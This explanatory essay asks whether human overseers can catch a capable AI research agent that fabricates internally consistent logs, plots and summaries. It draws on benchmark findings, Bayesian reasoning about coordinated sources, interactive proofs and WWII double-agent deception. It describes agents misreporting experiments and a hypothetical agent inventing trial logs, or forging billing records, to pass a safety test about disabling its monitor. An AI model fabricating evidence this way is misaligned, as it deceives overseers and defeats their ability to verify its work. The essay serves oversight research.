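# Can human overseers detect consistent fabricated evidence from a capable AI?

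## What the question is, and what an overseer can check

Human oversight of AI means having people judge what an AI system has done before anyone relies on it. In some fields, AI systems now write much of the code and run many of the experiments, so people increasingly judge the work from records instead of examining it directly. AI systems write many of those records too. If a system fabricated records that agreed with one another, a person searching for contradictions might find none. Whether people could detect the fabrication some other way is an old question in intelligence work, auditing and the study of scientific fraud, and a newer one in AI safety.

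AI companies have already moved some way towards judging from records. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. It also quotes two OpenAI researchers. Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more, and a colleague who posts as "roon" wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's model to read what the first one produced. These two remarks describe the situation that matters here, though they don't show how common it is.

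### A safety test and its evidence

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model will switch off the software that monitors it when doing so would help it finish a task. The company gives the test to an AI research agent, which can plan experiments, write and run code, and report results with little supervision. The plan is to run 500 trials, 100 in each of five kinds of task, and the model passes if it switches off the monitor in fewer than 1% of them. The agent reports that the model did so in 2 trials, or 0.4%, and therefore passed. It supplies the code, the logs of the runs, some plots, a written summary and a favourable review by a second AI.

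The overseer is the person who must decide whether the company can accept this report. An evidence channel is a route by which information reaches the overseer, and here there seem to be five: code, logs, plots, summary and review. The agent produced the first four. Another AI wrote the review, but the agent assembled the folder that AI read. The agent could have left a file out, or asked for three reviews and passed on only the most favorable.

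A deceiver controls a channel if they can write, alter or suppress what comes through it. The agent controls four of the five channels and has a good deal of influence over the fifth. It can't tamper with some other channels, such as the cloud provider's bill or a record that the monitoring software keeps on a separate server, at least if the company has set up its computers properly. Control depends on who has access to what, and an overseer can be wrong about that.

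### What the overseer can look for

The easiest thing to check is whether the evidence contradicts itself. The overseer counts 500 log entries, two of them flagged, and sees the same 0.4% rate in the plot and the summary. The folder is internally consistent, meaning that its pieces agree with one another. If the summary had given the rate as 0.5%, arithmetic alone would have exposed an error, because 0.5% of 500 trials is 2.5, which is not a whole number.

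Psychologists have automated checks of this sort. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a study of the numbers in papers written by AI research agents, describes two. The GRIM test flags averages that are impossible for the stated sample size. The program statcheck recomputes p-values, a common measure of statistical significance, from the other figures in a paper. Its makers ran it on roughly 250,000 p-values and found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers. Both tools need only the paper itself, so they are easy to use but cannot show whether the experiment took place.

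Suppose instead that the agent never ran the trials. It wrote a short program that produced 500 plausible log entries, two of them flagged, then ran its ordinary plotting code on them and wrote the summary from the plot. The reviewing AI compared the files and found that they matched, because they all came from one invented log, just as in the honest case they all came from one real experiment. The overseer therefore can't use a perfect score on the test for contradictions to distinguish the two cases. An honest folder may even contain more contradictions than a fabricated one, since a run that crashed and restarted can leave duplicate entries and a summary can contain a mistake. Agreement among sources with separate origins is stronger evidence.

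To learn whether the trials happened, the overseer needs an external check, which tests the claim against something the agent does not control. Someone else could rewrite the test and run 50 trials on a machine the agent cannot reach. The overseer could also check the bill for machine time. If each trial takes ten minutes, 500 trials take more than eighty hours, so a bill for two hours would be a reason to doubt the claim.

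Re-running an agent's own code is easily mistaken for an external check. It establishes that the code produces the reported numbers, but not that the code measures what the paper claims. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a reviewer who re-ran the first drafts of five papers by an autonomous research agent and reproduced all the reported numbers. In one run, the regenerated paper matched the submitted one byte for byte. Four of the five drafts still needed major revision, mostly for faults of interpretation. In one, the same database supplied both the truth and the labels for the audit, so the audit had no independent standard. Similarly, in the safety test, a program that reads from an invented log will produce 2 out of 500 every time it is run.

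Tracing a number back to the file it came from is a stronger test than looking for contradictions, though it too may use only files in the agent's folder. Alfaqeeh and colleagues first tried the simplest version, which accepts a number if it appears anywhere in the agent's result files. It accepted between 87% and 95% of the numbers that manual inspection found to lack proper support, because the files contain so many figures that almost any value appears somewhere. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57 for the cost of a quantum circuit, but the only 1.57 in the files was a step's running time in seconds.

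Their improved checker compares the words around a number in the paper with the words around it in the files, and tests whether slightly altered values would match just as well. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were traceable. This helps catch careless reporting. But as Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out, certification shows that the recorded files support a number, not that the experiment was sound, so a number copied correctly from a fabricated log would pass.

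The overseer can also look for evidence that should exist but does not. If the log covered only four of the five kinds of task, its entries could still be consistent with each other, and only someone with the plan at hand would notice the gap. Five hundred trials on real machines also usually leave behind timeouts, abandoned first attempts and temporary files, so a folder with 500 clean entries and nothing else is a little odd.

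*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes a benchmark of AI research agents, reports a real case of missing evidence. The benchmark gave each of nine agents fifteen open scientific problems and asked for a paper on each, with the code and logs. On one problem, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included those families at only one setting. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every run had finished, and took the list of expected runs from the launcher instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete and no missing outputs, although four planned runs had never been scheduled. Anyone who compared only the launcher, checker and outputs would have found nothing wrong. The gap came to light because the plan, written before the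 results, included the four missing runs.

Missing evidence alone is a weak sign of fabrication, because honest but careless workers also fail to keep records. Of the 135 submissions to the benchmark, 128 lacked adequate files or records that the task required, such as a timestamped plan or a separate training log for each repetition.

### Fabrication, error and overstatement

An overseer can find that a report is wrong without learning why, because fabrication, honest error and overstatement can all produce much the same folder. The agent in the example may have invented the log, which is fabrication. It may have run all 500 trials on last month's model because a settings file pointed to the wrong place, which is an honest error. Or it may have run them on easy versions of the tasks, where the model had little to gain from switching off the monitor, and then written that the model is safe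 in general, which is overstatement, a larger claim than the evidence supports.

The benchmark papers show that fabrication is hard to tell from error in practice. An AI judge found that 114 of the 135 submissions failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. Typical faults in the judge's notes were a claim of 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and a claim of ten repetitions where there had been nine. Lee and colleagues call the submissions that failed not honest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. Of the 53 numbers without proper support, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six had no source in the files, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues decline to call even those fabricated, since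 an agent may compute a value and never save it.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the reporting did not match the record, and that outright invention was probably not the main problem. This seems right, but their labels show only where a number came from, not why the agent used it. Some papers gave the older method's score as the new method's score. The agent could have copied the wrong number by mistake or picked it because it looked better, and the label would be the same. The count of failures is also uncertain. When they had a different AI model judge 30 of the submissions in a somewhat different set-up, it passed 12, while the original judge had passed 6.

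Misleading evidence that looks convincing doesn't indicate an intent to deceive, either. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents could produce compelling but badly misleading safety assessments without any plan to deceive. Developers train these systems partly on human approval. Where human judgement is unreliable, this training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. An agent trained this way might produce a flawless-looking set of evidence simply because reviewers have approved similar sets before.

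In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack the confirmed cases of AI deception they would need to learn its signs. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome, and separate it from behaviour that misleads without any such aim. An opossum that plays dead is acting on instinct, and a dog that whines at the door may only have learned that whining leads to the garden. A poker player who bluffs, however, is acting on a belief about what the opponent will think, and would act differently if that belief changed.

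Researchers have to know what an AI system believes and wants to classify it correctly, and the usual test cases leave this unclear. In one, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it included stage directions about its ramrod posture, so the response looks more like fiction than an attempt to fool anyone. In another, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and it maintained this so firmly that they thought the prompt had changed its belief. If so, Gemini was not lying, because it believed what it said.

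They consider several remedies and find them all incomplete. One is to label a case deceptive when the model's written reasoning contains a plan to deceive. This works for models that write such plans down, but it labels every model that deceives without doing so as honest. They also consider cases from ordinary use, which avoid artificial set-ups but leave room for more rival explanations. They do see promise in agents that take actions, since an action can contradict a statement. If an agent runs a program to invent log entries and then writes "all trials completed", an overseer who can see a command history the agent could not edit has come close to catching it deceiving.

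A false result is a reason to reject the report whatever produced it, so motive hardly matters for the decision about the safety test. It matters a great deal for the next report because a strategic deceiver, unlike a bug, can adapt when the overseer starts asking for the bill. It might forge the bill or make sure that the machines were busy for eighty hours.

### Getting help from other AI systems

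An overseer who cannot repeat 500 trials or follow every line of the code needs help. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the approach in its research agenda on human judgement as reducing a hard problem to easier ones that people can judge dependably. In the safety test, the overseer might ask an AI helper to find every trial in which the monitor stopped for any reason, and then read those few trials personally. Other methods have two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

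Recursive oversight repeats the step until the pieces are small enough for a person to judge. One helper checks the code, another compares the logs with the plan, and further helpers check the work of the first ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such proposal, recursive reward modelling, which stacks AI evaluators in layers that ultimately rest on human judgement. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses such protocols in production, although asking a second model to read the first one's output is a rough version of the idea. If every helper reads the same folder that the agent prepared, adding helpers makes the search for contradictions more thorough but brings in no outside evidence.

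In both arrangements a person makes the final judgement, and how well people judge is an open research problem. AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda lists "systematic human error" as a topic in its own right and names limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among its causes. Its research questions include whether more time to reflect helps people who rate AI output, whether the chance to question the stronger model helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, and whether people given AI assistance tend to ignore it or follow it uncritically. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call the human judgements on which AI training and auditing depend "strikingly under-examined", and they list checking work that exceeds the checker's expertise among the main bottlenecks.

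The agenda's questions about auditing come closest to the safety test. AISI expects that, by default, nearly all the material a human auditor sees will be fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive enough to catch the rare failure. The overseer of the 500 trials, for example, may have approved forty honest reports that month, each with tidy logs and a favourable review, before this one arrived. AISI also expects that auditors will often not know the code under review. It wants trials with human auditors to find out which procedures and AI tools help, and what risks the tools bring.

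## When agreement among sources is evidence

In the safety test, the log, code, plots, summary and review all indicate that the model passed. Most people find five agreeing sources more convincing than one, and probability theory explains why people are usually right to do so. It also shows how quickly this reasoning fails once one party may have written all five.

### Independent sources

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a source confirms a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.2, its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. An overseer using Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds of the claim by this ratio, so even odds become 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%.

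If the sources are independent, each further confirmation multiplies the odds by another 4.5. All five would confirm a true claim with probability 0.9⁵, about 0.59, and a false one with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. Together, five confirmations multiply the odds by 4.5⁵, about 1,845, which would raise an overseer's belief in the claim from 1% to about 95%. Their agreement is strong evidence even though each source alone would confirm one false claim in five.

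The philosopher C. I. Lewis pointed out in 1946 that a false witness could tell any of a vast number of stories, so several witnesses telling the same one by chance would be like drawing the single white marble from a large lot again and again (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*). Agreement on an odd detail is therefore stronger evidence than agreement on a likely one, a point that *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) applies to eyewitnesses in court. If two people who had never spoken each invented a log of the same 500 trials and picked two trials at random as the failures, they would pick the same pair once in 124,750 attempts on average, but one person who wrote both logs could match them every time.

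Two reports are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, hearing one report doesn't help us predict the other. Olsson (2002) defends this definition at length in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*. Before we know whether the claim is true, one independent report can still lead us to expect the other. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, gives the example of two children and a leak in the bathroom. When the son reports the leak, the father expects the daughter to report it too, but only because he now thinks there is a leak. If the daughter were repeating what her brother said, her report would add no evidence. Olsson notes that if one witness slightly influences another, their agreement is weaker evidence but still counts.

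Each source must also carry some weight by itself. The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that agreement among independent witnesses could justify belief even if no single report had any credibility. But a report with no credibility has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of these ratios together still gives 1, so their agreement provides no evidence. Michael Huemer proved this in 1997 for two witnesses who say the same thing, and Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who report different things.

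Poston accepts the proof but disputes the lesson drawn from it. Poston tells of noticing a shadow in a toddler's bedroom, hearing the toddler say a word that sounded like "snake", and hearing an older child say during a game that there was a snake. Poston dismissed each clue at first, then considered them together, searched the room and found a snake. The story describes well how people come to notice evidence. But the shadow and the remarks helped only because a real snake made them more likely, and both sides of the dispute assume that the witnesses are independent.

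### When one party may control every source

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that one party controls every source and would make them all confirm the claim whether or not it is true. In the other 95% of cases the sources are independent, as before. The probability that n sources all confirm a true claim is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9ⁿ, and for a false claim it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ. The likelihood ratio of unanimous agreement is the first divided by the second:

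(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ)

The table compares this with two other cases: sources that are certainly independent, and a controller who fabricates only when the claim is false.

| Sources, all confirming | Certainly independent | 5% chance of control, fabricates either way | 5% chance of control, fabricates only if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
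| 4 | 410 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 1,845 | 12.1 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 3.4 million | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 12 trillion | 3.3 | 2.4 |

The possibility of control hardly changes the ratio for a single source, but it cuts the ratio for five from 1,845 to 12.1, which is lower than the figure for four. The ratio stops rising because honest sources rarely agree on a falsehood. If five sources have all confirmed a false claim, the probability that someone arranged their agreement is over 99%, and a sixth source under the same control would confirm it too. The denominator, which is the probability that every source confirms a false claim, therefore settles at 0.05.

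The top of the ratio keeps shrinking as sources are added, because honest sources sometimes fail to confirm even a true claim. Twenty honest sources would all confirm a true claim only about 12% of the time, whereas a controller would produce twenty confirmations every time, so unanimity among many sources is evidence of control. An overseer who began at even odds on the claim would put the chance of control at 15% after five confirmations and 46% after twenty. As the number of confirmations grows, the ratio falls towards 1, the value at which agreement is no evidence for or against the claim.

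The ratio falls only if honest sources are a little unreliable. If they always confirmed a true claim, the ratio would climb towards 20 (1 / 0.05) and stay there. The agent's plots and summary are like this because they come from one log, so a perfect match between them is no reason for suspicion. An overseer needs to know how much disagreement honest evidence of the same kind normally contains before calling a set of evidence too neat.

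A controller who fabricates only when the claim is false is perhaps more realistic, since an agent whose model really passed the test has less need to invent evidence. True claims then get only honest confirmations, so the numerator is 0.9ⁿ. The ratio is slightly lower for any number of sources, and it now falls below 1 at 29 sources and keeps falling towards zero. With 29 or more sources, unanimous support is therefore evidence against the claim.

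A competent fabricator would not supply 29 perfect confirmations, however, because it could copy the honest pattern and let about one source in ten dissent. Eighteen confirmations out of twenty would then be as likely from the fabricator as from honest sources reporting a true claim. No matter how many sources of this kind the overseer collects, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the probability that, if the claim is false, someone has fabricated the whole set well. If that probability is 5%, the eighteen confirmations give a ratio of about 20, and an overseer who starts at even odds can never get past about 95% confidence. To reach the ratio of 1,845 that five independent sources seemed to provide, the overseer would have to believe the probability of such a fabrication is below about 1 in 1,845.

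This ceiling does not apply to sources outside the controller's reach. Suppose four sources that may be under common control have confirmed the claim, for a ratio of 13.1. A fifth source of the same kind lowers the ratio to 12.1. If the fifth is instead an external check with the same modest accuracy, it multiplies the 13.1 by the full 4.5, to about 59. A second independent check would raise the ratio to about 265. In the safety test, one confirmation from a machine the agent cannot tamper with is therefore stronger evidence than any number of extra files in the folder.

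The 5% figure is an assumption, and everything above is sensitive to it. The overseer of the safety test already knows that the agent can write to most of the channels. The overseer doesn't know whether it would use that access to deceive, and can't determine this from the folder itself.

### Unanimous witnesses

The same pattern appears when nobody intends to deceive. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models police line-ups in which one witness after another picks out the suspect. Its accuracy figures come from an earlier experiment with a staged crime, in which 48% of witnesses failed to identify the culprit when he was in the line-up and 80% still picked someone when he was absent. Assuming that those 80% chose at random among six people, each witness had about a 13% chance of picking an innocent suspect.

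They then assumed that 1% of line-ups have a hidden bias, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description. In a biased line-up, every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or innocent. Starting from a 50% probability of guilt, confidence peaks after three unanimous witnesses and then declines, without ever reaching 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten in agreement are weaker evidence of guilt than three. The decline starts so early because witnesses at a fair line-up are so unreliable that three of them would all pick out a guilty suspect only about 14% of the time.

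Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law under which the Sanhedrin, a court that tried most capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant if all the judges found him guilty. They use modern estimates of how often juries err, assume a 1% chance that a trial is biased, and find that the probability of guilt falls as the vote approaches unanimity. The calculation is only illustrative. Judges talk to one another, so their votes are not independent, and Gunn and colleagues admit that their figure for how a biased court would vote is arbitrary.

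The shared fault can also lie in a computer. Cryptographic software often needs to check that a number is prime, and each round of a common test catches a non-prime at least three times in four. Sixty-four rounds should leave at most one chance in 2¹²⁸ of missing it. But a stray memory error could change a single bit of the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 in ten trillion over a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the risk the designers had calculated. Extra rounds don't reduce this risk, because they all run on the same faulty program. Similarly, an overseer who re-runs the agent's code a hundred times won't expose a fault that affects every run in the same way.

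Their model treats a line-up as either fair or badly biased, and it assumes the failure rate instead of measuring it. They suspect that a rate under 1% is too optimistic for real line-ups, and a higher rate would make agreement even weaker evidence. They also consider failures that leave some information intact, such as a flawed laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. If the test still works slightly better than chance, confidence dips as the flaw becomes apparent, then rises towards certainty as results accumulate. So a large amount of evidence can still reveal the truth when a controller only biases the reports, but not when the reports have no connection with the facts.

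### Why a more coherent story need not be more probable

So far, every source has made the same statement. Evidence is usually more varied, and its parts can support each other without repeating the same claim. For example, one witness might say that John was at the scene of a robbery, a second that he owns a gun, and a third that he deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. Philosophers call this mutual support coherence. It requires more than consistency, since statements about unrelated subjects can be consistent without supporting each other.

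In general, overseers can't assume that a more coherent folder is more trustworthy since, as Olsson observes, a well-made novel may be far more coherent than reality. Several philosophers have therefore asked whether coherence at least tracks truth when the sources are independent and each is partly reliable.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, show by example that it need not. Their sources are independent in a strong sense: each responds only to the fact it reports, whatever the other facts are and whatever the other sources say. All are equally reliable. Take two sets of three statements, A and B, each with a 5% chance beforehand that all three statements are true. The sets differ in how they are likely to be wrong:

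| | All true | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% |
| Set B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% |

Suppose three sources assert the three statements. If each source's report has a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability that the whole set is true rises to 61% for A and 65% for B. If the ratio is only 2, the probabilities are 17% for A and 15% for B, so A becomes the more probable set. Good sources rarely assert two falsehoods, so the main risk is a single false statement, which is more likely in A. Poor sources may well assert two falsehoods, and B is very likely to contain two.

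A coherence score that depends only on the statements and their probabilities must be the same in both situations, because only the quality of the sources differs. Ranking A above B is misleading when the sources are good, and the reverse ranking is misleading when they are poor.

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, reaches a similar result for the simplest possible case, in which two independent witnesses make the same statement. Each witness is either perfectly reliable or merely guessing, and nobody knows which. A guesser makes the statement with a probability equal to the claim's own starting probability. If h is that starting probability and r is the chance that a witness is reliable, the probability of the claim after both have spoken is

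(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

If two witnesses agree and each has a 50% chance of being reliable, the formula gives 93% for a claim that starts at 10% and 89% for one that starts at 30%. The claim that started lower ends up higher because two guessers would seldom both come up with it. If each witness has only a 10% chance of being reliable, the results are 33% and 45%, because the witnesses are probably guessing and the low starting probability counts for more. Olsson proves that any measure of coherence will sometimes favour the wrong claim in such pairs, unless it gives every case of full agreement the same score, in which case it can't help compare them.

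The two proofs are open to some dispute. Olsson objects that the example of the two sets rules out only measures that rank one set above the other, not measures that rate them equally coherent. Bovens and Hartmann themselves think the weakest assumption is that any two sets can be compared. The proofs also don't make coherence useless. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more coherent set was usually the more probable one for almost all the established measures. Hartmann and Trpin argue in *Why Coherence Matters* that coherence is probably our best guide to truth when more direct evidence is unavailable.

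This seems reasonable as a rule of thumb, but these results are about independent sources. Lewis thought it absurd that unreliable witnesses could serve the truth if they "fudged their stories into agreement". Bovens and Hartmann exclude sources that act in unison because nobody could distinguish them from a single source. An agent that writes the log, the plots and the summary is a single source in this sense, however well the three fit together.

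### Questioning sources separately

Detectives who suspect that two people have agreed on a story question them in separate rooms. Computer scientists have worked out what this can achieve in mathematics. In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power but may lie. The verifier chooses some of its questions at random. The method works if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement, while no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

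Even a single prover can't lie freely under this kind of questioning. Suppose it claims to know the total of a polynomial formula with 100 variables, added up over every way of setting each variable to 0 or 1. There are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, far too many for the verifier to try. The verifier can use a procedure called the sum-check protocol:

1. The prover states how the total depends on the first variable, as a polynomial in that variable alone.
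2. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
3. The verifier picks a random number for the first variable and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value there.
4. They repeat this for each of the remaining variables. At the end, every variable has a number and the verifier calculates the formula's value itself.

If the original total was false, the prover has to give a false polynomial to pass the second step. Two different polynomials of low degree have the same value at only a few points, so the random number almost certainly leaves the prover with another false value to defend. This repeats each round until the verifier's own calculation exposes the lie. Adi Shamir built on this technique to prove that a verifier with one prover can check exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. These are the problems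 a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

A second prover helps the verifier a great deal if the two provers cannot communicate. Suppose they claim that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. The verifier picks a border at random and questions each prover without revealing what it asks the other. It asks the first for the colour of the region on one side. It asks the second about either the same region, in which case the answers must agree, or the region across the border, in which case they must differ.

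If the claim is false, any colouring the provers prepare in advance has at least one bad border, and if they prepare two different colourings, they will disagree about some region. On a map with 1,000 borders, each round has at least a 1 in 4,000 chance of catching them, so they have less than a 1% chance of getting through 20,000 rounds undetected. A single prover that heard both questions would never be caught, because it could give the same colour whenever the questions named the same region and different colours whenever they did not.

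For a map this small, the verifier could ask for the whole colouring and check it. The method is useful for maps that are too large to write down but can be described by a short program. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that a verifier with two separated provers can check exactly the problems in NEXP, a result known as MIP = NEXP. A solution to such a problem may be exponentially long, too long for the verifier to read. In the proof, the provers answer questions about an encoded version of the solution. The encoding spreads one error to many places, so the verifier needs to ask only a few questions. NEXP contains everything in PSPACE and, most researchers believe, much more.

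The provers may plan together as much as they like before the questioning begins, but after that they must not be able to share the questions or coordinate their answers. If they can, they count as one prover, and the verifier can check only claims in PSPACE.

These theorems apply to statements whose truth follows from information the verifier already has, such as a map or a formula, even if nobody has time to work out the answer. The verifier has no such information about whether 500 trials took place last Tuesday. Suppose two copies of an agent share a complete invented log, and the overseer questions them separately about individual trials. They can give the same answers that two honest witnesses would give from a real log with the same contents. Any method of questioning would then accept the dishonest pair as often as the honest pair.

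Separate questioning works on people because they rarely prepare an answer to every question. It would also catch two AI systems whose shared story had gaps, but a shared file with 500 detailed entries leaves few. Debate between AI systems, which draws on the same theory, has the same problem when the dispute is about an event. A formal proof could show that a rate of 0.4% follows from the log, but an external check is still needed to find out whether the log records anything that happened.

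## Wartime deceptions that ran through many channels

In the Second World War, German intelligence and a British sabotage service both relied on radio reports from enemy territory that the enemy was writing. Germany saw little that contradicted the false picture of Britain it received before the Allied landings of 1944. Officials in London, however, received a clear warning from the Netherlands in March 1942 and spent nearly two years explaining away it and later warnings.

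### Double Cross

During the Second World War, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, ran German spies as double agents who sent Germany only the reports that British officials had approved. Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, claims that MI5 in effect controlled the whole German spy network in Britain from the fall of France in 1940 to the Allied return there in 1944. In those years, travellers from the Continent could enter Britain legally only through Sweden or Portugal, and MI5 could screen them fairly easily. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that coordinated the reports, and he wrote this account for internal use in 1945.

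*Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001) counts 21 agents whom Germany sent to Britain ahead of its planned invasion. Twenty surrendered or were captured, and the other committed suicide. New spies often carried the address of an established agent to contact in an emergency, and that agent was almost always already working for MI5.

Masterman's committee met weekly from January 1941. It tried to stop the agents' reports from contradicting one another or anything Germany could learn elsewhere, but made sure they were not too alike. MI5 kept the reports true wherever it could. If Germany asked an agent about factories in Wolverhampton, the agent or a substitute went to look at them as a spy would. Agents spent months or years building a reputation this way before MI5 used them for an important lie.

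The most successful agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom MI5 called Garbo. Before Britain accepted his help, Pujol spent nine months in Lisbon inventing reports from England with a map, a guidebook and a few reference books. Tavares recounts that German submarines prepared to attack a convoy he had invented in one of these reports. Masterman counted 14 agents and 11 well-placed contacts in Garbo's organisation by spring 1944, all imaginary except Garbo. By August the organisation had sent about 400 secret letters and 2,000 long radio messages.

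### Fortitude

By early 1944 the Allies could not hide that they would land somewhere between Cherbourg and Dunkirk. Operation Fortitude South was meant to make Germany expect the main landing in the Pas-de-Calais, opposite Dover. The route there was the shortest and most obvious crossing, as English Heritage's *D-Day's Bodyguard* explains, so the plan reinforced a belief Germany already held. If it worked, Germany would treat the real landing in Normandy as a diversion.

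To make a second landing believable, the planners needed a second army, so they created the First United States Army Group (FUSAG), a mixture of real and imaginary formations, and made it appear to be in south-east England. An agent called Brutus, a Polish officer, claimed to be working at its headquarters. Another, Tate, reported the railway arrangements for taking its troops to their ports, supposedly after befriending a railway clerk. A third, Treasure, reported seeing hardly any troop movements in the south-west, where much of the real invasion force was gathering.

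Signallers produced the radio traffic that the imaginary divisions would have sent. According to Tavares, when a real unit was ready to move to its port, it stopped transmitting and a small team continued its traffic from the old location. The Allies also set out dummy landing craft for German aircraft to photograph. A parallel plan, Fortitude North, used similar methods in Scotland to threaten Norway, though some of the fake radio traffic went unheard because the German listening units in Norway had moved to Finland.

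Tavares writes that by May 1944 Germany believed there were 79 divisions in Britain, when there were really 52. The Allies later captured a German map dated 15 May that showed how thoroughly Germany had accepted the false positions.

A deceiver usually has to guess what the target believes, but Britain could read many of the coded German messages that assessed the agents' reports. The Eisenhower Foundation (2025) describes these decrypts, known as Ultra, as a constant check on whether Germany believed the agents. When the decrypts showed that Germany thought there was a full British army in Scotland, the agents reported one. MI5 also studied the questions Germany asked each agent and the money it paid. In January 1944 officials hesitated to use Brutus for the deception, then went ahead because secret intelligence showed that Germany trusted him. Germany never asked the agents for details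 of the artificial harbours that the Allies were building, which suggested that it knew little or nothing about them.

### The channels Britain did not control

Masterman lists six main sources of German information about Britain and claims control of only one, the agents. Any of the other five could have contradicted the agents' story.

| German source | Why it did not expose the plan |
|---|---|
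| Air reconnaissance | British fighters kept most aircraft away, and those that got through could see dummy craft |
| Intercepted radio traffic | Britain staged much of it |
| Prisoners of war | Men captured in Normandy came from real units that the agents had reported correctly |
| Pre-war knowledge and newspapers | Neither was likely to reveal where divisions were in 1944 |
| Neutral embassies | German staff officers wanted troop locations and gave little weight to diplomatic gossip |

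The prisoners even strengthened the deception by confirming what the agents had said about units now in France. This made Germany more willing to believe the same agents about units still in England, many of which did not exist.

The system also had leaks, and Masterman thought it narrowly survived them. An informant code-named Ostro, working from Spain or Portugal, sent Germany reports from invented agents in England. Masterman's committee feared that Ostro would guess the right landing area, but its schemes to get rid of Ostro failed. Late in 1943 Britain sent home some German internees who had almost certainly learned about one double agent and very likely about Tate, but MI5 saw no serious reaction.

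The worst scare came in May 1944, when German officials tricked Artist into leaving Portugal and took him to Germany. Artist was an officer of the Abwehr (German military intelligence) who was secretly helping Britain, and he knew enough to expose several of the best agents. MI5 shut down one of its most trusted groups of agents but kept using Garbo and Brutus, and the Allies landed before German investigators had resolved the case.

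Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, argues that leaks and uncontrolled channels seldom spoil a deception that supports what the target already believes, because people are good at explaining away contradictory evidence. The leaks involving Artist and the internees only weakly support that view, because Germany seems to have run out of time in Artist's case, and nobody knows whether the internees' story reached anyone important.

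### Explaining away what did not fit

On 9 June, three days after the Allies landed in Normandy, Garbo sent a long report in which he argued that the landing was a diversion. He claimed that the Allies had 75 divisions, when they had about 50, and pointed out that no FUSAG formation had taken part. Two German armoured divisions then moved towards Calais, and an infantry division that had orders to leave the Calais area stayed there. Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, cited Garbo's reports after meetings with the high command, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South*.

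Masterman estimates that about seven divisions remained near Calais for a fortnight when they might have gone to Normandy. The agents' contribution to this is uncertain, and Masterman declines to divide the credit among the agents, the radio traffic and the dummies.

Before the landings, Germany had little contradictory evidence to explain. That changed as weeks passed and nobody landed at Calais. Masterman writes that Germany never stopped believing in the second attack and decided that the Allies had dropped it because the first had gone so well. Similarly, when false threats to Norway came to nothing, German officers supposed that the Allies had changed their plans or that Britain had fooled an honest agent with dummy craft.

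MI5 once tried to expose one of its own double agents to Germany. It wanted to give Germany a false idea of how Britain ran such agents, so that the others would look genuine by comparison. The agent deliberately made "crass and blatant" mistakes, but Germany went on trusting him. Heuer retells this as perhaps the most extreme example of a target explaining away contradictory evidence.

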